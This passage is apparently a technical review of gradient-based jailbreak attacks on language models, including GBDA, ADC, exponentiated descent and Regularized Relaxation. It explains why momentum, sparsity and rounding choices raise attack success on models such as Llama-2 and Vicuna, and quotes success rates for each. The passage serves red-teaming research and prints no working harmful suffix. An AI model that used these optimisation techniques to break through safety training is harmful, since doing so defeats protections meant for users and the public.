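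GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, optimises a probability distribution over suffixes. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token at every position a score $\theta_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To draw a sample, the attack adds random noise $n_j$ from a Gumbel distribution and applies a softmax with a temperature $T$:

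$$x_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\theta_j + n_j)/T\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl((\theta_k + n_k)/T\bigr)}$$

The result is a random blend. As $T$ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single token, and each token is selected with the probability its score implies. The formula is smooth in the scores, so the attack can average the loss over several samples and improve the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose *mip*, *tal* and *rov* have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The noise happens to be 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the sample is a blend of 39% *mip*, 58% *tal* and 3% *rov*. At a temperature of 0.2, the same noise gives 12% *mip* and 88% *tal*, which is close to a real token.

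After optimising the scores, the attacker draws real suffixes from the distribution and tests them until one works. Guo and colleagues point out that some draws can fail even when the optimisation succeeds, because the smooth loss only approximates the average loss over real tokens. Geisler and colleagues add that although a low temperature makes each sample close to one token, nothing pushes the underlying probabilities towards a single choice. If every position in a twenty-token suffix had the probabilities in the example, the most likely suffix would come up in only about 0.03% of draws.

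Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to fool text classifiers, and it cut one model's accuracy on a news-sorting task from about 95% to 2.5%. Fooling a classifier is much easier than jailbreaking a model because any wrong label counts as a success, whereas the target loss requires a particular sentence. GBDA was one of the two continuous methods that failed completely in Zou and colleagues' exact-string test.

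### The update rules side by side

Let $g_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of token $j$ at one position. Projected gradient descent, which Geisler and colleagues use, subtracts a multiple of the slope from each weight. The result usually lies off the simplex, so the method then moves it to the nearest point that is on it:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi(x - \eta g), \qquad \Pi(s)_j = \max(s_j - \psi,\, 0)$$

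The projection $\Pi$ subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every entry and sets negative results to zero, with $\psi$ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its slope and then divides by the total:

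$$x_j \leftarrow \frac{x_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{-\eta g_k}}$$

The factors are always positive, so no weight can become negative and dividing by the total is enough to return to the simplex.

Both rules choose the new weights by minimising the predicted loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. Projected descent measures the move by squared distance. Exponentiated descent uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between new and old weights. Raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.002 adds very little to the squared distance but doubles the ratio.

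ADC, short for Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization, uses an additive step with momentum. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, keep a running velocity $v$, which in the usual form of momentum follows

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta v$$

where $\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. The method then sets all but the largest weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The number of weights it keeps falls as the attack progresses.

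To compare the projected and exponentiated rules, take one position with three words and a step size of 0.5.

| | mip | tal | rov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Slope | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Additive step | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| After projection | **0.30** | **0.40** | **0.30** |
| Multiplicative step | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| After normalisation | **0.49** | **0.37** | **0.14** |

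After the additive step, the weights total 1.15, so the projection subtracts 0.05 from each. The multiplicative step multiplies the weights by 0.78, 1.16 and 1.28, which leaves a total of 0.94, and the method then divides each weight by that total.

Both rules move weight from *mip* to *rov* and *tal*. *Rov* has the lowest slope, and under projected descent it gains 0.20, twice as much as *tal*. Under exponentiated descent it gains 0.04, about half as much as *tal*, because it started with a third of *tal*'s weight. As long as no weight reaches zero, the changes under projected descent depend only on the slopes, while exponentiated descent also scales each word's change by its current weight. The overall sizes of the two moves are not comparable, since a step size of 0.5 means something different in each rule.

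### What happens to weights near zero

The difference matters most for a word with little or no weight in the blend. If *mip* and *tal* have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and *rov* has none, the same slopes and projected step give *rov* a weight of 0.20. Exponentiated descent keeps *rov* at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. In exact arithmetic, the multiplicative rule never reduces a positive weight to zero, although a computer may round a very small weight to zero. Projected descent often sets weights to zero. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.5, the step in the table would have removed *mip* entirely, and a later gradient could have brought it back.

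Another way to stay on the simplex is to optimise softmax scores by ordinary gradient descent. Hu and colleagues reject this for ADC. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a score $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = x_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k x_k g_k$$

The gradient on a token's score is multiplied by that token's weight, $x_j$, so when the weight is close to zero, the gradient is too, however much the token would lower the loss. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, uses a text classifier with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Its relaxation starts with a score of 20 for the original token and 0 for all others, which gives the original about 99.994% of the weight. Each other token has a weight of about two billionths, and the gradient on its score shrinks in proportion.

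Exponentiated descent has this problem to a lesser degree, even though it also multiplies by the current weight. Its update amounts to subtracting $\eta g_j$ from the logarithm of the weight, without the extra factor $x_j$. The table shows the difference in a two-word problem by listing how many steps the better word needs to reach half the weight. The loss falls by 1.0 for each unit of weight that moves to the better word, and the step size is again 0.5.

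| Starting weight | Projected descent | Exponentiated descent | Gradient descent on softmax scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 10 | about 110 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 19 | about 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 28 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 2 | never | cannot start at zero |

A word takes longer to recover if its starting weight is smaller. This delay grows with the logarithm of the inverse weight under exponentiated descent, but in proportion to the inverse weight under softmax scores, where a word's weight can become too small to recover within any realistic run.

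The softmax problem is well known in reinforcement learning, where programs often use softmax probabilities to choose between actions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives a gradient with the same factor and adds that the scores must go to infinity for one option to have all the probability. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary gradient ascent moves towards the option worth 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 steps to escape. This happens because the middle option is worth more than the average while the worst option is still common, and the middle option's higher probability makes its score grow faster than the best option's.

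It is less clear how far this explains GBDA's weakness, because Guo and colleagues optimise their scores with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size. If the gradient on a score has been tiny for a long time, this division largely cancels the factor $x_j$. Hu and colleagues' argument therefore applies fully to plain gradient descent and to momentum, but only partly to GBDA.

Exponentiated descent can also stall. *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (Chen, Li and So, 2024) proves this with the two-word problem above. For any number of steps, there is a starting point so close to the wrong corner that the method is still near that corner at the end. The same can happen at any non-stationary corner of a simplex, meaning a corner where some small move would lower the loss to first order. In an attack, the corners are real tokens, so very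 small updates may mean that the search is close to an unsuitable token, not that it has found a minimum.

Starting far from the corners does not always help. Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which exponentiated descent starts in the interior, drifts towards a bad corner and stays there for an arbitrarily long time, while projected descent moves towards the best solution. This shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens with language models. The delay also depends on the word's history, because the logarithm of its weight adds up all the past slopes. A word that was at a disadvantage for 100 steps therefore needs about 100 equally favourable steps to recover. Projected descent does not build up this disadvantage, because a weight that reaches zero cannot fall any further.

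### Why ADC uses momentum and several starts

Short steps avoid the errors of long jumps, but they can leave the search stuck in a local minimum, which on the simplex is a blend of tokens that no small change improves. Hu and colleagues argue that the relaxed loss has many local minima and that most are useless for a jailbreak. They designed ADC's optimiser to escape them by using large steps, high momentum and several starting points.

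Momentum helps a search cross small rises in the loss, since the velocity from earlier steps carries it on when the current gradient points back. In ADC, which sets most weights to zero after every step, momentum probably also helps words whose gradients are too small to keep their weights above zero in a single step. Suppose a word keeps its weight only if a step raises it by at least 0.20, but its gradient supplies only 0.05 per step. Without momentum, the weight returns to zero every time. With $\mu = 0.9$, the velocity builds up over successive steps and raises the weight by 0.205 on the fifth. With $\mu = 0.5$, the increase can never exceed 0.10. Hu and colleagues give a similar reason for their choice, saying that the gradient at a single point may be of little help under the sparsity constraint and that momentum draws on earlier gradients.

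Their experiments support this. Without momentum, ADC succeeded on 4.0% of requests to Llama-2 and 11.9% of those to Vicuna. Moderate momentum raised the rates to 27.7% and 38.1%, and the high setting they adopted raised them to 96.2% and 99.8%. By contrast, success on Llama-2 stayed between 83.8% and 96.2% when the step size varied by a factor of a thousand.

Momentum also lengthens the steps. Under a constant gradient, the velocity grows to $g/(1-\mu)$, so high momentum could have helped simply by making the search move faster. Two of the Llama-2 runs make this unlikely. One had no momentum, and the other had high momentum with the step size reduced so that both would move equally fast under a constant gradient. The run without momentum succeeded on 4.0% of requests and the run with high momentum on 83.8%, so accumulating earlier gradients seems to matter more than moving faster.

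ADC also starts from several random blends, optimises them independently and stops as soon as one produces a jailbreak. If each start had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a request that is hard from one start is probably hard from the others. The extra starts are practical because each step takes little computation. By Hu and colleagues' count, sixteen full runs of ADC use 93% as much computation as one standard run of GCG.

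Geisler and colleagues' attack instead deals with local minima by returning to the best suffix found so far when progress stalls, and by periodically raising the step size again after lowering it. Both groups found that the end of the search can be slow. ADC slows down once the loss is low, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its large fixed step size. In one version of ADC, Hu and colleagues pass the best suffix to GCG for a short final search.

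### What the convergence theorem proves

Biswas and colleagues prove that exponentiated descent converges to a critical point of the relaxed loss if the loss is differentiable, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the step size is small enough. At such a point, shifting a little weight from one token to another does not lower the loss to first order.

Biswas and colleagues call this a point of zero gradient, which is too strict for a search confined to the simplex. In the two-word problem, for example, the minimum lies at a corner where the slopes are −1 and 0. The proof they rely on, from *An inertial forward-backward algorithm* (Boţ, Csetnek and László, 2014), uses a definition that accounts for constraints.

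That earlier proof also does not quite fit. Biswas and colleagues describe each step as minimising the predicted loss plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty, and treat this as a special case of Boţ and colleagues' algorithm. But Boţ and colleagues assume that the gradient of the function used to construct the penalty changes at a limited rate. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this gradient contains the logarithm of each weight, which goes to minus infinity as the weight approaches zero. The assumption therefore fails at the edges of the simplex, where Chen and colleagues found that the method can stall.

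Part of the result holds without the borrowed proof. Suppose all weights start above zero and the run settles on some blend. If a token missing from that blend had a lower slope than the tokens in it, the rule would multiply the missing token's weight by a factor greater than one at every late step, so the weight could not shrink to zero. Unequal slopes within the blend would also keep the weights changing. The final blend must therefore be a critical point. This argument does not show that the run will settle, or how long it would take.

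Even with a complete proof, the theorem would have little bearing on the attack that Biswas and colleagues used. A critical point can be a poor local minimum, or a saddle point, where the slopes balance but some combination of moves would still lower the loss. The researchers also note that the theorem excludes models with non-smooth components such as ReLU, a function with a kink at zero, and does not cover the Adam version of the attack, which they ran in their experiments.

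Adam can change the direction of a step as well as its size. On the first step, it divides each slope by its own size, which leaves only the sign. If three tokens have slopes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the plain rule moves weight towards the third, but Adam multiplies all three weights by the same factor, and normalising then restores the original blend. The experiments also add a penalty that favours a single dominant token, which has a kink wherever two tokens tie for the largest weight.

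The theorem also concerns only the relaxed loss. It doesn't limit the loss after rounding or show whether a reply is harmful. The evidence that the method converges quickly in practice is experimental. Biswas and colleagues report that the median loss approached zero within about 200 steps on all four of their request sets, but success after rounding ranged from 20.5% to 60.0% across five models.

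### The 60-second comparison

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues found early evidence that a relaxed attack could keep up with token search on a chat model. They gave projected descent, GCG and GBDA 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 1.3 7B and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 87% | 28.2 |
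| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

In one minute, projected descent took about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18, yet their success rates were nearly the same. Each GCG step required far more computation because it tested up to 256 candidates. With 100 prompts, chance could easily explain the four-point gap, but not the 47-point lead over GBDA.

Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 prompts in parallel with projected descent and divided the time between them, so the limit of 60 seconds per prompt means 25 minutes for the whole group. The comparison therefore measures how many prompts an attacker can process in a given time, not how soon the first jailbreak arrives. The researchers also tuned projected descent on the same model, using half of the prompts, and describe no similar tuning for GCG. Neither point explains GBDA's low success rate, because they tuned GBDA at least as extensively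 and it took slightly more steps per second.

GBDA and projected descent both run gradient descent on blends, so the difference in their results shows how much the kind of relaxation matters. When Geisler and colleagues removed the extra features of their projected descent attack one at a time, the mean loss rose only from 0.078 to 0.092. They concluded that most of the advantage over GBDA came from optimising weights on the simplex directly. The experiment does not separate the possible causes of this advantage, which include GBDA's random sampling, its softmax scores and the spread-out distributions it can end with.

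Later tests broadly agree with the 2024 ranking. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) found that GBDA still trailed most other methods on newer models. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents built stronger attacks partly by adapting ADC, also compared existing methods at equal compute on random target strings. Projected descent and GCG had nearly equal average losses (4.44 and 4.43), while GBDA's was 11.01.

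## Why low loss on blended tokens can be lost in rounding

A relaxed solution often no longer has a low loss after rounding. Hu and colleagues found that directly rounding ordinary relaxed solutions raised the loss sharply, because most of those solutions spread their weight over many tokens.

### Where the gap comes from

Suppose that the loss were linear in the weights at each position, with the other positions held fixed. The loss of a blend would then be the weighted average of the losses of its tokens:

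$$L(x) = \sum_j x_j\,L(e_j)$$

If a blend's loss were the weighted average of its tokens' losses, at least one of those tokens would have a loss no higher than the blend's, because an average is never lower than its lowest member. The attacker could put that token in place, repeat this at each position, and finish with a real suffix at least as good as the relaxed one. Some minimum would therefore lie at a corner of the simplex. If the relaxed search had reached the lowest possible loss, taking the token with the largest weight at each position would not raise the loss, because every real suffix that the blends could round to would have that same loss.

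In a language model, however, the loss is not linear. The model averages the tokens' embeddings and passes the result through dozens of layers, so the loss of an averaged embedding is not the average of the tokens' losses. In the invented vocabulary, a blend of 60% *mip* and 40% *rov* has the embedding (0.2, 0), which belongs to no word. Developers train the model only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its response to this blend may not resemble its response to either word.

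For two tokens $u$ and $v$, with weight $w$ on $v$ and $\Delta = e_v - e_u$, the difference between the average loss and the blend's loss is

$$(1-w)\,L(e_u) + w\,L(e_v) - L(\text{blend}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1-w)\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives at some point on the line between the two embeddings. If the loss curves upwards along that line, the blend does better than the average of its tokens, and it can do better than both of them. The table continues the earlier example, with *mip* fixed in the first position and a blend of *mip* and *rov* in the second. The loss follows the curve $1.10 - 4.7w + 5.5w^2$, where $w$ is the weight on *rov*.

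| Weight on *rov* | Loss of the blend | Average loss of the two words | Probability of the target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure *mip*) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.26 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.42 |
| 1 (pure *rov*) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.15 |

The blend at 0.4 is almost the best on the line, yet both real words have a high loss. The gradient gives no warning of this. At a relaxed minimum, all the tokens in a blend have the same slope, so the linear estimate predicts that rounding to any of them is free. The whole rounding gap comes from the curvature. If $\delta$ is the move from the blend to its largest token, $x_{\max}$ is that token's weight and $D$ is its distance from the farthest other token in the blend, then

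$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta \;\le\; \tfrac{M}{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le (1 - x_{\max})\,D$$

A relaxed search avoids GCG's long jumps while it runs, but has to make one at every position when it rounds.

Under this bound, halving the weight on the other tokens quarters the largest possible gap, which is why most remedies try to concentrate the weight on one token. Small gaps can still add up across positions. If each of twenty positions had 90% of its weight on one token and the same curvature as the example, rounding would add 0.055 to the loss per position and 1.1 in total, even without any interaction between positions.

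*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) studies a different attack, which optimises an embedding to disrupt a reasoning model. The tokens that replaced the optimised embedding were often further from it than the attack could tolerate.

### Entropy projection

Geisler and colleagues limit how evenly a blend can spread its weight. They measure the spread with the Gini index, a form of entropy:

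$$S(x) = 1 - \sum_j x_j^2$$

The index is 0 for a single token and $1 - 1/k$ for an even blend of $k$ tokens. After each gradient step, the attack compares the blend $x$ with the even blend $c$ of the same $k$ tokens. If $x$ is too close to $c$, the attack pushes it directly away:

$$x \leftarrow c + R\,\frac{x - c}{\lVert x - c \rVert}, \qquad R = \sqrt{1 - S^{*} - 1/k}$$

where $S^{*}$ is the highest index allowed. With three or more tokens, the push can make a weight negative, so the attack then projects back onto the simplex. One round may not reach the required index, but repeated rounds eventually do.

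A blend of 60% *mip* and 40% *rov* has an index of 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, the projection triples the blend's distance from an even split and returns 80% *mip* and 20% *rov*. The relaxed loss rises from 0.10 to 0.38, while the discrete loss stays at 1.10. The rounding gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.72 only because the relaxed solution got worse. The attacker benefits only if later gradients, computed nearer to real tokens, lead to a better word. A smaller rounding gap is weak evidence that a regulariser helps unless the discrete loss also falls.

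In Geisler and colleagues' own test on Vicuna, adding the projection lowered the mean loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.009. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.013, almost twice the difference itself.

The test was also easy, because the loss was already close to zero without the projection. Two other parts of the attack reduce the harm from rounding. The simplex projection sets many weights to zero, and for one example prompt on Falcon the two projections together cut the candidate tokens per position from about 65,000 to about ten. The attack also rounds the blends after every step and keeps the real suffix with the lowest discrete loss, so a run of 1,700 steps has 1,700 chances to find a suffix whose loss stays low after rounding.

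Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* that the error from relaxation was still large when they used entropy projection, which was one reason they tried penalties instead.

### Sparsity that depends on progress

Hu and colleagues tie the number of weights that ADC keeps at each position to the attack's progress:

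$$S = e^{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of target tokens that the model mispredicts, meaning that some other token is more probable at that point. With eleven mispredictions, $S$ is about 60,000, which is more than Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, so there is no limit at all. With two, each position can hold about seven tokens. With none, $S$ is 1 and every blend becomes a real token.

When $S$ is not a whole number, the attack keeps one more token at some positions than at others. One misprediction makes $S$ equal to 2.72, so in a twenty-token suffix, 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and six keep two.

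Hu and colleagues also write the rule as $S = e^{\text{loss}}$. With a summed loss, $e^{\text{loss}}$ is one divided by the probability of the target sentence, so the limit tightens smoothly as that probability rises. Their worked example uses $S = 1.2$, which is possible under this version but not when $S$ depends on a count of mispredictions. At $S = 1.2$, sixteen positions hold a single token and four hold a blend of two, so rounding changes very little.

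Either version lets the search recover from a bad rounding. If the loss jumps when the blends become real tokens, the model mispredicts more of the target sentence, so $S$ rises and the positions can hold blends again.

Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed limits on the same 520 requests:

| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
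| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

These results are the best evidence that controlling the blends matters. With a limit of one, every suffix consists of real tokens after each step, so there is no rounding gap. The attack still does poorly on both models, so blends help the search. With a limit of three, the attack works on Vicuna but never on Llama-2, probably because nothing forces a three-token blend towards a single token and rounding can discard up to two-thirds of its weight. Hu and colleagues do not list the losses before and after rounding for these runs, so we can't confirm this from the table.

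A short search among real tokens can repair much of the remaining damage. In a harder test, where the attack had to make Llama-2 output an exact string, ADC succeeded on 32.6% of strings. With half as many starting points and a final 100 steps of GCG, the rate rose to 75.4%. Part of this gain may be unrelated to rounding, because ADC also slows down at low loss.

Other ways of keeping a search close to real tokens have done worse. In *Claudini*, a variant of ADC that set the sparsity of each position from its entropy ended with a loss of 12.1 on random target strings, compared with 0.12 for the best variant. Another method, PEZ, rounds its continuous vectors to the nearest real tokens at each step, computes the loss and gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded vectors. The loss is therefore always measured on real tokens, but the gradient is computed at a different point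 from the one it updates. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports that PEZ underperformed for jailbreaks.

### The penalties in exponentiated descent

Biswas and colleagues add two penalties to the relaxed loss $F$:

$$F(X) - \tau H(X) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde X \mid X)$$

Here $X$ holds the weights, $\tilde X$ is the rounded version, and $\tau$ rises from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ during the run. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when a blend spreads its weight evenly. Up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler term is the negative logarithm of the largest weight, so it is lowest when one token has all the weight.

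As printed, the penalties pull in opposite directions. Subtracting the entropy rewards an even blend, while the other term rewards a single token. For a position with two tokens, the larger of which has weight $p$, the sum of the two penalties divided by $\tau$ is

$$(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Without the constant, this is 0 for an even split, −0.28 for a split of about 0.78 to 0.22, and 0 for a single token. The penalties therefore favour the uneven blend over a real token, and do not favour a real token over an even split.

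The problem is worse with a full vocabulary. For 32,000 tokens, the sum is lowest when the largest weight is only about 0.12 and the rest is split equally among the other tokens.

Yet Biswas and colleagues report the opposite effect. They plotted the largest weight at each position, averaged over 50 requests to Llama-2, and found that it rose markedly when they added the two penalties. They also describe the entropy term inconsistently, writing in one passage that it encourages smoother distributions and in another that both terms encourage sparsity.

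A sign error in the printed formula would explain the mismatch. If the attack adds the entropy instead of subtracting it, both penalties are lowest at a single token. Adam's rescaling of the gradients could also be responsible, because a run may then not settle where the printed penalty is lowest.

Sharper blends should have a smaller rounding gap. The plot from Biswas and colleagues shows that the blends became sharper, but they give no success rates or discrete losses with the penalties switched off, so it is unclear whether the attack also became stronger.

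### Near-zero loss and low success

The contrast between loss and success is clearest for exponentiated descent. Biswas and colleagues report that the median loss fell rapidly to near zero consistently across models. Yet the attack's success rate ranged from 20.5% on Llama-2 to 60.0% on Mistral, under a strict judge that required two models to agree.

The captions do not specify whether the plot shows the relaxed or the discrete loss, and its meaning depends on which it is. The relaxed loss seems more likely, because Biswas and colleagues define the cross-entropy loss on the relaxed weights, and the caption in the earlier paper refers to the loss that the method optimises. But the attack also computes a discrete loss after every step to choose its final suffix, so they could have plotted that instead.

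If the plot shows the relaxed loss, the search for blends worked and the attack failed later. Rounding may have raised the loss, or the model may have produced the target sentence and then nothing harmful. The plot doesn't show which happened. It does suggest that relaxed loss explains little of the 39.5-point difference between Mistral and Llama-2, since the loss was near zero on both.

If the plot shows the discrete loss, rounding cannot be the main problem. A median near zero would mean that at least 100 of the 200 suffixes for Llama-2 made the target sentence very likely. Biswas and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model would have produced that sentence in those cases. Only 41 attacks succeeded, so at least 59 replies would have begun with the target sentence and still been judged failures, which would support the critics of the target sentence.

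Suffixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 16.5% of requests to Llama-2, only four percentage points below those optimised on Llama-2 itself. On Mistral, suffixes from Llama-2 and Vicuna succeeded on 47.0% and 49.0% of requests, compared with 60.0% for suffixes optimised on Mistral itself. On Vicuna, optimising a single suffix for 50 requests at once worked better than optimising one for each request, with success rates of 37.5% and 31.5%.

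If rounding preserved the low loss that the attack reached on a particular model and request, a suffix tailored to them should have a larger advantage. The small advantage could mean that rounding raises the loss a lot, but it could also mean that the target loss only weakly predicts harmful replies. Some requests may also succeed without an optimised suffix, which the comparison did not test.

### Pulling free embeddings towards the average

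Attacks on free embeddings have a harder rounding problem, because their vectors can end up far from every token. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a penalty on the distance from the average embedding $\bar e$ of the whole vocabulary:

$$L(e_1,\dots,e_n) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2$$

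During the search, weight decay shrinks every vector slightly towards zero at each step. This serves as a pull towards the average embedding, which is close to zero in these models. After the search, the attack rounds each vector to the nearest token.

A vector can be close to the average without being close to any one token. The average of the four invented words is (0.5, 0.75). A vector at that point has no penalty, although its nearest word, *tal*, is 0.56 away. The word *sen*, at (2, 2), has a large penalty because its squared distance from the average is 3.81.

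The penalty can still shorten the distance a vector moves when it is rounded. A free vector at (5, −4) is 5.66 away from its nearest word, *mip*. Moving it halfway to the average cuts that distance to 2.39. Moving it to the average itself cuts the distance to the nearest word to 0.56, but that word is now *tal*, and every other vector moved there would also round to *tal*. A useful penalty has to keep the vectors within the range of real embeddings while keeping them distinct from each other.

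Chacko and colleagues compared their attack with Schwinn and colleagues' free-embedding attack, rounding both in the same way after 250 steps. On Llama-2, the older attack succeeded 6% of the time and the new one 38%. But the new attack also started from slightly noisy embeddings, capped the size of gradients, changed the step size during the run and used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, instead of signed gradient steps. Chacko and colleagues also tuned its initial step size for each model.

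A second experiment helps to separate these changes by switching off only the weight decay.

| Model | Older attack, rounded | New attack, no decay | New attack, decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 6.0% | 33.0% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna | 19.0% | 19.5% | 58.5% |

On Llama-2, most of the gain came from the other changes. Weight decay added 7.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 17 points (200 requests per run, treating the runs as independent). On Vicuna, the other changes made almost no difference and weight decay added 39 points. Chacko and colleagues do not report the loss before and after rounding, so the improvement on Vicuna may come from a smaller rounding gap or a better search.

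The papers on exponentiated descent and Regularized Relaxation share several researchers, the same 200 requests and the same success threshold. They also list identical figures for the older attacks, which makes a comparison possible:

| Model | Free embeddings, rounded | Projected descent | Exponentiated descent | Regularized Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 38.0% |
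| Vicuna | 19.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 63.0% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Mistral | 30.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 67.0% |

Regularized Relaxation has the highest rate on every model, even though it does not confine the search to the simplex and has no term that favours real tokens. A suffix can therefore survive rounding even if the search leaves the simplex. The rates for projected descent come from the researchers' own implementation, because Geisler and colleagues had not released their code.

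### Rounded tokens that no text produces

Even a suffix with no rounding gap may be impossible to type. Chat services accept text, which a program called a tokeniser splits into tokens by fixed rules. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens *ro*, *v* and *rov*. An attack may produce *ro* followed by *v*, but when someone types this as text, the tokeniser returns the single token *rov*. The model then receives a different input, with a different loss.

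None of the regularisers above prevents this, because each treats *ro* and *v* as valid tokens. GCG's usual safeguard is to convert each candidate suffix to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) applies this check to every attack it tests.

The standard check covers only the suffix, and it rejects many candidates but misses some. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, examined 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The standard check rejected 54.7% of them. Checking the whole conversation rejected 56.4%, because tokens can also merge where the suffix meets the user's request or the chat markers. The stricter check affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the standard check were unreachable.

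Relaxed attacks probably fail the retokenization check more often than GCG does. GCG changes one token at a time in a suffix that has usually already passed the check, and more than half of its candidates still fail. Rounding can change all twenty tokens at once. An experiment that feeds the rounded tokens directly into the model would count suffixes that fail the check as successes, although no user could enter those tokens through a chat window.

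## The view that the target sentence is the wrong goal

Critics of the target sentence point out that an attack can fail even when the search finds a suffix with a very low loss, rounding does not raise the loss, and the model opens its reply with the target sentence. This can happen because the loss covers only the opening, while the judge evaluates the whole reply. The critics hold that a reply that opens by agreeing often gives no real answer, and that attacks succeed more often with a different goal.

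### How a likely opening can go with failure

Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the judge counts the reply $y$ as harmful and 0 if not, and let $T$ be the set of all replies that open with the target sentence. Written as a sum over individual replies, the earlier formula for the probability of a harmful reply becomes

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_{y \in T} p(y \mid q, s)\,r(y) \;+\; \sum_{y \notin T} p(y \mid q, s)\,r(y)$$

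The target loss depends on a different sum:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(s) = -\log \sum_{y \in T} p(y \mid q, s)$$

Zhu and colleagues point out that the probability of an opening is the total probability of every reply that begins with it, harmful or not. The loss does not contain $r(y)$, so a search can lower it by making harmless replies with that opening more likely.

In the invented example below, a model has only four possible replies, and the table lists their probabilities under two suffixes.

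| Reply | Harmful? | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentence, then an answer | yes | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Target sentence, then a joke | no | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Different opening, then an answer | yes | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | no | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Target loss | | 0.08 | 2.30 |
| Chance of success | | 2% | 65% |

An attack that minimises the target loss keeps suffix A and discards suffix B. A low loss also leaves little probability for replies with a different opening, only 8% in total at a loss of 0.08. Success therefore depends almost entirely on how the model continues the target sentence, which the loss does not measure.

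*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports a case in which GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B give the target sentence a probability above 60%. That is a summed loss below 0.51, low enough to guarantee the sentence under greedy decoding. The model then completed the reply harmlessly, in a tone the researchers call almost mocking.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments show how often attacks avoid a refusal and still fail. When they ran GCG with the standard target sentence on Gemma-2, 4% of the attacks ended in a direct refusal, but only 11% succeeded. Another 17% of the replies were incomplete, and 68% were off topic, vague or unrealistic. Llama-2, an older model, directly refused in 72% of the attacks. The criticism therefore applies much more to Gemma-2 than to Llama-2, where most attacks failed at the start of the reply.

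### Consistent objectives

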